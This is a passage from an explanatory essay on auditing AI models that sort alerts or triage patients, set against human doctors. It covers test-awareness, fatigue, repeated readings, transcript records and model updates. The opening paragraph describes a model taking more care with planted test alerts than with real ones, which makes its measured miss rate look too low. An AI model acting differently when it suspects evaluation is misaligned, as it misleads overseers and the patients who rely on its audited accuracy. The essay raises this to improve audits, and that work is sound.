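A language model that sorts alerts may also behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas a blood analyser works the same way on a patient's sample and a test sample. If the model takes more care with planted alerts than with real ones, its measured miss rate will be too low. A model can also mistake real events for a test, as when Anthropic's models treated real organisations as part of a simulation. Checking a random sample of past decisions avoids much of this problem, because the model made those decisions before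 anyone chose them for the audit.

### Where AI has the advantage

Software doesn't get tired, so a model can process its millionth record in the same state as its first. Long runs of minor cases don't make it less attentive either. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each linked to self-reported major errors. Exhausted doctors may also be more inclined to blame themselves, so the survey can't show how many errors fatigue causes.

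A company could also, at little expense, have a model read every record five times and investigate any record it flagged at least once. This helps only with errors that vary between readings. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 serious cases on a single reading, ten because it always misses them and ten through random lapses. Five readings would reduce the total to about ten misses. Fifty readings would do no better and would produce more false alarms.

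Srirag and colleagues tried a related method in their triage study, taking the most common of five answers from the same model. This helped none of the six models and made four of them worse. Repeated readings may be more useful for finding doubtful cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers should prompt human review.

An AI system can keep a complete record of what it read and wrote, while a hospital chart leaves out much of what the doctor saw. Investigators can also rerun a model's decision with one fact changed. The records are useful only if someone searches them, which outsiders can do too. For example, Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its four intrusions.

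Perhaps the biggest advantage of AI systems is that a company can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas thousands of doctors have to learn to recognize a kind of patient they overlook. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent, compared with a version released about ten weeks before the announcement. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses. Both figures suggest much faster change than in US emergency departments, where Medicare data showed no significant trend in missed heart attacks from 2006 to 2014, although neither figure is a miss rate for emergencies.

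An update can introduce a new mistake just as quickly. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals repeat their audit after every material change, because a model can become more accurate on average while failing more often on the cases that doctors also get wrong.
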